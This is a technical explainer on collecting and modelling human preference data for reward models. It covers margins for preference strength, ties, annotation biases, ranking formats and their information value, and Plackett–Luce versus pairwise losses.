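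Three to five people judged each pair independently. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result to a whole number. If those three answers were more than 2 points apart, they dropped the pair. For example, they would drop a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the three most similar answers, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 average to about −0.3, which rounds to 0. The researchers also excluded pairs with a result of 0, which made up 22% of the samples, from training because they considered them too uncertain. They ended up with 7,118 pairs.

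Agreement on the raw answers was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. After filtering, kappa was 0.878, which the researchers take as a sign of good reliability, but it was bound to rise because the filters remove disagreement. The lower figure better reflects how well individuals agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference.

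The preferences closely followed the helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to show these differences.

The written reasons averaged about 100 words. An AI model classified 77.5% of them as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% verbosity. Training on the reasons didn't produce a better reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, a model trained to write the reasons before naming the winner scored 88.1%, while one trained to name only the winner scored 90.0%. The reasons seem more useful for checking whether annotators followed the guidelines.

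### Strength as a margin in the loss

In the standard loss, a slight preference and an overwhelming one have the same effect. Touvron and colleagues changed this by subtracting a margin *m* from the difference in scores:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator states a stronger preference. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss with no margin is 0.31 and the shift in the scores is 0.27 of the maximum. A margin of 1 raises these to 0.69 and 0.50, and a margin of 3 raises them to 2.13 and 0.88. The reward model therefore has to score two responses further apart when people see a big difference between them.

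Meta's researchers tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness data. This table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator, by the strength of the annotator's preference:

| Margins, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
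| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain is small, at half a point overall and at most 1.6 points for the strongest preferences. Accuracy varies much more between columns than between rows. Even without a margin, accuracy fell from 79.1% on the clearest pairs to little better than guessing on the closest ones.

A margin also changes what the scores mean. With the standard loss, a 73% preference for A produces a gap of about 1 point. If every annotator also reports a preference strength that sets a margin of 1, the gap grows to about 1.6, and the scores exaggerate how often people would choose A. Touvron and colleagues saw something similar in practice. The margin pushed scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin had a stronger effect. They warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

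Wang and colleagues tested another way to use the strength. They multiplied the whole loss by it:

loss = −m × log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

With *m* running from 1 to 3, a "much better" record counts as much as three "slightly better" ones, without requiring any particular gap in the scores. On RewardBench, the resulting model scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for both the standard loss and the margin loss. When the researchers started from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% with scaling, 93.0% with a margin and 92.7% with neither. They also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so a lead of about 1 point is only modest evidence for scaling.

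### How to model ties

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so a tie needs some addition. The simplest is to count it as half a win for each response:

loss = −½ log σ(a − b) − ½ log σ(b − a)

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so each tie pulls the scores together. But the loss is the same whether a hundred people all see no difference or fifty prefer A and fifty prefer B.

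A model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967 gives ties a probability of their own. It supposes that people name a winner only when one side leads by more than a threshold *m*:

P(A wins) = σ(a − b − m)

P(B wins) = σ(b − a − m)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With a threshold of 0.5, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% and 20% are ties. With equal scores, 24% are ties, and with a gap of 3 points, about 5% are. Developers can estimate the threshold from the data along with the scores. The expression for a win is the same as the one inside Meta's margin loss, but Meta's margin depends on the strength of preference the annotator reported, and there are no ties to keep the scores close to each other.

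### Whether to keep uncertain labels

Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose average was close to zero. Stiennon and colleagues tested such filtering on their reward model. Low-confidence labels improved its accuracy less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others did not help either.

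This is expected if uncertain annotators are still right more often than not. A two-way label that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, so ten uncertain labels carry roughly as much information as one confident label. Stiennon and colleagues do not quantify the benefit, and they worked with short summaries, so a project with noisier annotators might get a different result. The pairs that Wang and colleagues removed are also different, because confident people often disagreed about them.

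Discarding uncertain labels throws away a larger share of the data as a policy improves. In Meta's weekly batches, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" answers grew sharply because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Meta kept these pairs and gave them a margin of zero, which seems the safer default unless a project has tested discarding them on its own data.

### Position, length and formatting

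The layout of the screen can affect which response annotators choose. If they tend to favour the response they read last, and one model's responses always come last, that model gets an unfair advantage. Randomising the order, as Touvron and colleagues did in their evaluations, spreads this bias evenly across the models, although the bias still adds some noise to each comparison.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. If position caused this whole gap, its effect would be only about 0.13 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. The gap may not come from position at all, since Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have generated more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings favor the second response by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%), which fits that explanation, though reading order could also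 have affected the ratings.

The evidence for an effect of length is stronger. The summary project's models learned to write longer summaries than people did. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries.

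On news articles, the annotators preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. The three-sentence versions averaged 475 characters and received a mean quality rating of 6.23 out of 7, while the summaries averaged 314 characters and received 5.54. Among the three-sentence versions, ratings rose by 0.34 points for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, length would account for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point difference.

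Whether this is a bias depends on the task. A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues limited the problem by using only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Wang and colleagues instead told annotators to prefer the shorter response when everything else was equal. That keeps annotators from preferring a padded response when two are close in quality, but it also trains the reward model to favour brevity.

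There is less evidence on formatting. Wang and colleagues made it an official criterion, below correctness and above clarity, and wanted the annotation tool to display tables and lists properly, since annotators can't fairly judge a table that appears as raw symbols. Touvron and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes preferred one of two correct factual answers because of its style. Lambert lists formatting and verbosity among the known biases in preference data, together with prefix bias, in which the opening of a response unduly influences the choice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators seldom mentioned friendliness, humour or similar qualities in their written reasons (5.9%, by the AI model's count). But a pleasant tone can sway people without their knowing it, so their explanations can't rule out such effects.

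### A pilot study of annotation interfaces

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) compared two interfaces used by six trained annotators at Google, who had each spent at least six months judging summaries. With their usual interface, they picked the best of five summaries of a web article. The researchers then interviewed them about its problems and built a new version with more readable text. Clicking on a word now highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, which made it easier to check what a summary had covered. Instead of picking one summary, annotators now ranked as many of the best ones as they wished. They worked through 500 articles with each interface, and three annotators judged the summaries of each article.

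With the new interface, average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 and judging took longer, although the researchers had expected the interface to help. If annotators had picked all five summaries equally often, these kappas would mean agreeing on about 67% of articles with the old interface and 57% with the new one.

The drop in agreement can't be pinned on the highlighting tool, because the annotators knew the old interface well, were new to the other one, and had a harder task. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. The study also used sets of five, so it offers only indirect evidence about pairs. It does show that experienced annotators can become much less consistent about which summary is best when the interface and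 the surrounding task change.

All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, and another selected 509 of the 1,836 words the group highlighted. The researchers suspect that people may praise a tool because their employer made it. Activity logs were more informative. How often annotators changed their top choice before submitting was significantly related to how well they agreed on that article. An interface could record these changes as a sign of uncertainty without asking an extra question.

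## Choosing from or ranking several responses at once

An annotator who compares two responses has to read the whole prompt to make one judgment. If the prompt is a long post or conversation, much of the annotator's paid time goes to reading it. Developers can spread this reading time over more responses by showing K of them for each prompt and asking annotators either to choose only the best or to rank them all.

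### Picking the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues had people choose one of four responses. They explained that offering more options spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more responses. Their posts and articles were up to 500 tokens long and the summaries up to 75, so a long post could take more reading than all four summaries together. Each record held the prompt, the four responses and a number from 0 to 3 identifying the chosen one.

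Choosing the best of four responses yields three preference pairs, because the chosen response beat each of the others. The choice doesn't show how the other three rank against each other, so a close second looks the same in the data as a response that made no sense.

The written instructions were short. For the "vividly descriptive" task, annotators had to consider physical details and ignore abstract facts. A good summary had to be useful, state the important points accurately and make sense on its own. These criteria often conflicted, since each of the four summaries might have a different fault, and even the researchers found it hard to choose consistently. They suggest asking people to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. People who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real.

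Annotators also seem to have taken shortcuts. They preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked for copying, a fast way to make sure a summary was accurate. The researchers blame weak quality control rather than the number of candidates, though annotators presumably have more reason to take shortcuts with four summaries than with two.

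They used the same task to compare two policies, showing two responses from each and recording which policy produced the winner. This differs slightly from comparing single responses, because a policy whose responses vary widely in quality has an advantage when only the better of its two has to win.

### How annotators ranked responses for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers chose this format to collect comparisons faster. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts.

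The annotators did not start with the ranking. They first saw each response alone, next to the instruction, and gave it an overall quality score from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). They also answered a series of yes/no questions about it. The paper lists eleven of these:

- whether the response failed to follow the instruction, or met a constraint that the instruction set
- whether it made up information
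- whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- whether it contained sexual content or violent content (two questions)
- whether it encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them
- whether it denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice
- whether it expressed an opinion, or a moral judgment

At one stage of the project, annotators also had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

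After scoring each response separately, the annotator went to a page that showed all of them together. One screenshot in the paper shows several summaries of research on parrots, with positions from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". Annotators could give two responses the same rank, and OpenAI encouraged this when their quality seemed similar. The researchers later dropped the tied pairs from the reward model's training data.

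Ranking several responses raises the same conflicts between criteria as choosing from four, and does so at every position in the ranking. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The correct ranking of the same responses could therefore differ between the two stages.

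The reward model learned only from the order of the responses. Ouyang and colleagues used the separate labels to report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its responses to tasks such as summarisation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### How much each task can yield

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A task with n possible answers gives at most log₂ n bits each time it is completed. Choosing one of four responses therefore gives up to 2 bits. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, because they can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Choosing one of K responses implies K − 1 pairwise comparisons, and ranking them without ties implies K(K − 1)/2.

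| Task | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Implied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single choice from 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 12 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Single choice from 9 | 9 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 9 responses in three tiers of 3 | 1,680 | 10.7 | 27 |
| Ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 |

These figures are upper limits for an annotator who makes no mistakes. The pairwise figure also assumes that the annotator only picks the better response. If the annotator instead marks a degree of preference on an eight-point scale, the limit rises to 3 bits, which is higher than the limit for choosing one response from four.

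### Why 36 pairs are not 36 judgments

A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise preferences but contains far less information than 36 separate comparisons could. Thirty-six yes/no answers can form almost 69 billion patterns, of which only 362,880 correspond to a ranking. The rest contain contradictions. An annotator who places A above B and B above C has already placed A above C, so the eight pairs of adjacent responses in the ranking determine the other 28.

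Mistakes also spread from one pair to others. If an annotator misreads the best of the nine responses and ranks it last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. If different people had judged the 36 pairs separately, one misreading would have spoiled only one pair. Ouyang and colleagues call the comparisons from one ranking "very correlated" and had to change how they trained the reward model because of this.

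A better estimate of a ranking's value is the number of pairwise questions needed to produce the same order. A program could sort the responses by asking an annotator about two at a time, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, and 18 answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of them, so sorting nine responses takes at least 19 questions in the worst case. Some methods never need more than 19. A ranking of nine is therefore worth about 19 well-chosen comparisons, if the annotator is consistent. For four responses, the worst case is five questions.

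### An illustrative time budget

These counts ignore the time each task takes. Suppose that reading the prompt takes one minute, reading each response takes another minute, and each comparison between two responses takes 15 seconds. Choosing from a pair requires one comparison, choosing the best of four requires three, ranking four requires five, and ranking nine requires 19. Choosing from a pair then takes 1 + 2 + 0.25 = 3.25 minutes, and ranking nine takes 1 + 9 + 4.75 = 14.75 minutes.

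The table shows the most information an annotator could supply per hour under these assumptions. The second column of results is for responses that take five minutes to read. The last column is for the same responses when the annotator forgets the details and has to reread both responses for every comparison after the first.

| Task | Bits per hour, one-minute responses | Bits per hour, five-minute responses | Bits per hour, five-minute responses with rereading |
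|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Single choice from 4 | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Ranking of 4 | 44 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| Ranking of 9 | 75 | 21.8 | 5.7 |

When each response takes a minute to read, ranking nine gives about four times as much information per hour as pairwise comparison. Counting implied pairs instead would make it look eight times as productive. Choosing one response from four gives only 13% more information per hour than pairwise comparison, because it doubles both the information and the number of responses to read. The gain is larger when responses are short. If each took six seconds to read and the prompt still took a minute, choosing from four would give 56 bits per hour and pairwise comparison 41. Ziegler and colleagues faced a similar situation with their summaries.

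When responses are long, the gain from a single choice almost disappears, because the time spent on the prompt matters little. Rankings keep their advantage if annotators need to read each response only once. If they have to reread the responses in full for every comparison, ranking nine responses takes 19 pairwise comparisons and more than three hours, and it saves only the repeated reading of the prompt. Real annotators will fall somewhere between the last two columns, because they remember the gist of a response but have to go back to check a fact or a calculation.

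*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to give a simple preference between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When they also marked passages in both responses, the whole procedure took 455 seconds. The marked passages provided material for more than nine additional training pairs on average. These pairs were synthetic, so they are not equivalent to nine more human comparisons, but the result suggests that asking more about two responses the annotator has already read can take less time than adding a third.

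Time per prompt also limits how many prompts a project can cover. In the one-minute example, an hour is enough for 18 prompts with pairs but only four with rankings of nine. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated this trade-off, with a reward model in place of human annotators and a sorting algorithm choosing the pairs. It aimed to build test sets on which a reward model's accuracy would predict the performance of a policy that relies on that model. For the same number of comparisons, more responses per prompt helped when the reward model was picking the best of several responses, but the benefit faded quickly if the budget was small. More responses gave no significant advantage when the reward model was used to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The simulation counted only comparisons, so it left out the reading time that rankings save.

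### What a forced order leaves out

Some preferences don't fit in any order. Imagine an annotator who judges three summaries by accuracy, coverage and clarity, and prefers whichever summary wins on two of the three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Coverage | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

An annotator might prefer response A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and coverage, and C to A for coverage and clarity. Three pairwise comparisons would record this cycle, but in a ranking the annotator has to give up one of the three preferences, and the data don't show which one or that there was a conflict.

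Ranking also removes a way to catch careless work. If someone answers the three pairwise questions about three responses at random, the answers form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) one time in four, so developers could identify careless people by how often circles appear. A ranking can't contain a circle, even if it is random, so developers have to compare it with other people's rankings or give the same person the same responses again.

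Another problem is that the middle positions in a long ranking are often near-ties. Suppose nine responses have Bradley–Terry scores drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best response is then about 0.55 points ahead of the second, a gap at which people would prefer it 63% of the time. The fourth is only about 0.27 points ahead of the fifth and would be preferred 57% of the time, while the best is almost 3 points ahead of the worst and would be preferred 95% of the time. Once the ranking is split into pairs, though, "fourth beats fifth" looks just as certain as "first beats ninth". Allowing ties, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem and loses little data, since a tie between two of the nine responses removes only one of the 36 pairs.

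Memory is another limit. Ouyang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens, so nine of them could come to roughly 7,000 words. Scoring each response before ranking probably helped, because the scores gave annotators a rough order to start from. But annotators might not revise an early score after seeing better responses. Ziegler and colleagues found that context also affected scores more gradually. They at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the changing quality of the samples.

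### Best-and-worst choices and tiers

Developers can skip the least useful decisions by asking for only part of a ranking. In *best–worst scaling*, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1991, annotators usually see four items and name only the best and the worst. These two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, leaving only the two middle items, which are likely to be the hardest to separate.

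Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method by having people judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 people rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, people picked the most positive and the most negative term in sets of four. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten people judged each set, so both versions used the same total number of annotations. A term's score in the second version was the percentage of times people chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

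To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the annotations in half and checked how closely the resulting orders matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

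It's unclear how much of this would carry over to language-model responses. Each best–worst annotation covered four terms and required two answers, while each rating covered one term. That difference matters little when each item is a word or two, but four long responses take about four times as long to read as one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort, and they compared the method only with ratings, so their study doesn't show that it beats pairwise comparison or full ranking. Their design also relied on mixing each term with many others. A response can only be compared with other responses to the same prompt, so a project with four candidates per prompt has only one possible set of four for each prompt.

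Under the assumptions of the time budget, naming the best and worst of four one-minute responses takes at most four comparisons and yields 36 bits per hour, while a full ranking yields 44. The annotator should therefore stop early only if the last comparison is slower and less reliable than the others, as it often will be when the middle two responses are close.

For larger sets, annotators could sort the responses into *tiers*, such as good, acceptable and poor, without ordering the responses inside each tier. Nine responses in three equal tiers still give 27 pairs, and the nine missing pairs are mostly between responses of similar quality. Requiring equal tiers would be a bad rule, though, because annotators would have to call three responses good even if all nine were poor. If the tiers have fixed definitions and no required size, they also preserve some information about absolute quality.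 A ranking with many ties produces the same kind of groups, but without labels. Annotators could also order only the top few responses, as Gooding and colleagues allowed in their new interface. Ordering the top two of five gives seven of the ten possible pairs.

### OpenAssistant's ranking task

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote prompts, replied to them as the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. People wrote about 95% of the messages, so most of the ranked replies were not sampled from a model. The dataset is still a useful example of how to organise ranking among a large, mostly untrained group.

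Volunteers saw the conversation so far and two or more replies to its last message, and dragged the replies into order. They could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect. Under the guidelines, volunteers were to read every reply, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not rank by length. They were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.

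The paper's published settings allowed at most two replies to each message, which makes the ranking a pairwise comparison. They also required three rankings for each message, which the project had to merge into one. The settings changed during the project, so they may not apply to the whole dataset.

The merging used a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every pair of replies, a program counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then goes through these preferences from strongest to weakest, keeping each one unless it would complete a circle with those already kept. Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies. Three choose the order A > B > C, two choose B > C > A, and two choose C > A > B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. These results form a circle, even though no volunteer contradicted themselves.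 The program keeps the first two results and skips the third, which gives the order A > B > C.

Ranked pairs has difficulty when there are only three rankings to merge. *p-orderings* (2025), a mathematical paper on voting methods, points out that the method always gives a unique order if no two margins are equal. With three volunteers and three replies, a circle can arise only when every pair splits 2 to 1. All the margins are then equal, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides the winner. With two replies there can be no circle, and the method becomes a majority vote. In either case, the merged ranking doesn't record how divided the volunteers were, so a developer who trains on it treats a 2-to-1 decision like a unanimous one.

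## Turning choices and rankings into a training signal

Developers can use a pairwise comparison directly in the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. When annotators judge larger sets, developers can model the choice of the best candidate, model the whole ranking, or split the ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a comparison.

### Three losses for one ranking

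Suppose a reward model gives candidates A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an annotator ranks them in that order.

If the annotator had named only the best candidate, developers would use the *softmax loss*. The function that turns logits into token probabilities here turns the four scores into each candidate's chance of being the choice:

P(A is chosen) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644

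The loss is −log 0.644, or 0.44. Training raises A's score and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities of 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. B's score therefore falls the most, even if the annotator thought B a close second. Ziegler and colleagues used this loss to train on their choices among four outputs.

The *Plackett–Luce model* covers the whole ranking by repeating this choice. It combines a theory of choice that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959 with work on rankings by Robin Plackett in 1975. The annotator picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If s₁ is the score of the top-ranked candidate, s₂ the score of the next, and so on, the probability of a ranking of K is

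P(ranking) = ∏ᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)), for i from 1 to K − 1

In the example, the product is 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313, and the loss is 1.16. The first factor is the softmax probability for the single choice. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out that the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two candidates, and that adding the same constant to every score does not change the result.

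The third loss splits the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and averages the Bradley–Terry loss over them:

loss = −(average over all pairs) log σ(score of higher-ranked − score of lower-ranked)

Three of the six pairs have a gap of 1 point and a probability of 0.731, two have a gap of 2 points and a probability of 0.881, and one has a gap of 3 points and a probability of 0.953. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.207. OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it and Plackett–Luce as the two ways of training on rankings.

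| Loss | What the annotator supplies | Loss in the example | Loss if all four scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The best candidate | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Plackett–Luce | The whole order | 1.16 | 3.18 |
| Average over pairs | The whole order | 0.207 | 0.693 |

The three losses aren't directly comparable because, as the last column shows, a reward model that can't tell the candidates apart has a different loss under each formula.

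### Why multiplying the pairs gives the wrong probability

Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 0.289, the chance that six separate comparisons, each made without regard to the others, would all agree with the order A, B, C, D. This is close to the ranking's probability of 0.313, but it measures a different event. With these scores, separate comparisons would contradict one another 28% of the time, while a ranking never contradicts itself. Excluding the contradictory cases doesn't give the ranking's probability either, because it raises the figure to 0.40.

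The pairwise loss still works, ignoring only how pairs from the same ranking depend on each other. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A finishes above B in a ranking of four is 0.731, the same as if the annotator saw only those two. Each of the six terms in the loss is therefore correct on its own, and with enough rankings the loss is lowest at the right scores.

Dividing the pairwise loss by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight whether the annotator ranked four responses or nine, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss has more terms for a longer ranking. Ties are also easy to handle with the pairwise loss, because developers can leave out the tied pair, as OpenAI did. The basic Plackett–Luce model doesn't allow ties. If an annotator puts A first, ties B and C for second, and puts D last, one option is to add the probabilities of the two orders that fit, 0.313 and 0.139.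 For nine responses in three tiers of three, 216 orders fit.

### Why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted

OpenAI's researchers first shuffled the pairs from all the InstructGPT rankings into one dataset, but a single pass through it made the reward model *overfit*, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of its predictions for new ones. When they instead kept all the pairs from each prompt together as a single element of a training batch, the overfitting stopped, and they report much better accuracy and loss on held-out data.

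The cause seems to be repetition. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. When developers shuffle the pairs across the dataset, the same text can contribute to eight separate updates of the model's weights, so one pass through the data is more like eight for that response. By the later updates, a large network can reduce its loss by recognising the text instead of learning what makes a response good. Even when the researchers grouped the pairs, training for several passes quickly worsened results on held-out data, so they trained for only one.

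With grouping, the program scores each response once, computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and changes the weights once. Opposing pushes on a response's score also partly cancel before the weights change. In the example with four candidates, losing to A pushes B's score down by 0.27, while beating C and D pushes it up by 0.27 and 0.12. Grouping combines these into a single upward push of 0.12 (before dividing by the number of pairs), whereas shuffling would apply them at three different times.

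Grouping also takes much less computation. It needs K forward passes, or runs of the network, for each prompt, while the researchers count K(K − 1)/2 for separate pairs. For nine responses, that is 9 passes instead of 36, or instead of 72 if each response in a pair needs its own pass. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 pairs. The softmax and Plackett–Luce losses allow the same saving because they also need each score only once.

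Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer a related explanation of why repeated passes do harm. In their example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and people compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Each side wins some of the thousand comparisons, so training estimates the gap between the first two options at about the right size. The single comparison has only one winner, so its loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, and training to the end drives that gap towards infinity. There is a 27% chance that the third option wins this comparison, in which case training makes it look like the best of all.

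Preference data resemble the second case more than the first, because projects often collect one judgment per set of candidates. A ranking doesn't limit how far apart the scores can go under either the pairwise or the Plackett–Luce loss, because all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine agree with one another. In practice, the limits come from stopping early and from using the same weights to score candidates for every other prompt, which the three-option example leaves out.

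*Iterative Data Smoothing* addresses this problem by adjusting the labels as well as the model. After each pass, the method moves every hard label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. The model still learns the right scores for pairs that people compared often, and pairs compared only once have little effect. The researchers report that this improved reward training in small simulations and with neural networks.

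### What splitting a ranking costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had earlier compared the two ways of training on rankings in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They proved that with either the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or the split into pairs, the estimated scores converge to the true ones as the number of rankings grows. For a fixed K, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings, so halving the error takes four times as many rankings. They also showed that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less from one sample of rankings to another.

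The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- People rank exactly as the Plackett–Luce model describes, using one shared set of true scores.
- The true score is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response. This is like training only the last layer of a reward model, whereas OpenAI trained more of the network.
- The features and weights have limits on their size, which rules out runaway gaps like the one in the three-option example.
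- K is small. The researchers cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

Convergence also has a restricted meaning here, because Zhu and colleagues measure the error only for the kinds of difference that the data cover. They construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays worse than the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is. The comparisons give too little information about one part of the space, so the policy can choose a response whose score is high only by chance. Neither way of handling a ranking removes this problem. Zhu and colleagues address it by lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly.

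The efficiency result holds only for large samples. For limited data, the proven guarantee for the full likelihood is worse, since its error bound contains an extra factor of K², or 81 for rankings of nine. The paper attributes this to a loose proof, and its simulations support that explanation. With three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its lead was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. However, the simulated rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model itself, which gave the full likelihood an advantage because its assumptions were exactly right.

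None of this shows how much is lost by splitting a ranking into pairs. To estimate that, it helps to know which pairs are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the known property that, under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs with no candidate in common are independent. A ranking of K candidates therefore contains K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down), such as A against B and C against D in the example.

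The reason is easier to see if the model is described another way. The annotator adds a separate random error to each candidate's score, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, and then sorts the candidates by the totals. This gives exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. Comparing A with B and C with D involves four different errors, so one result carries no information about the other. But A's error affects both its comparison with B and its comparison with C, so a high value makes A more likely to win both.

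Keeping only the disjoint pairs would waste most of a ranking of nine, leaving just four comparisons. As a fairer measure, the next table shows how many independent comparisons of random pairs from the same candidates would estimate the scores as precisely as one record does. It covers the simplest case, in which annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and all the candidates are equally good. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

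| Record and loss | Worth in independent comparisons | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, softmax | 2(K − 1)/K | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Ranking, split into pairs | 1.5 × K(K − 1)/(K + 1) | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Ranking, Plackett–Luce | 2(K − H) | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting therefore loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine, a modest amount that would change if the candidates differed greatly in quality. Under either loss function, a ranking of nine is worth less than the roughly 19 questions it could replace if the annotator were perfectly consistent, because here the annotator's choices are as uncertain as possible. The format matters much more than the loss function. Moving from a single choice among nine to a full ranking multiplies the information by at least six, if people rank the lower places as carefully as the top one.

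### Where people may depart from the Plackett–Luce model

Wang, Liu and Jin doubt one consequence of the model. Their learning method needs many repeated comparisons of the same two items. If the model were right, they could show an annotator several copies of item A and several copies of item B, ask for one ranking, and extract a series of independent comparisons between A and B. But they say a real evaluator is unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently, because someone who prefers A will rank all its copies first. They consider better models of human rankings an open problem.

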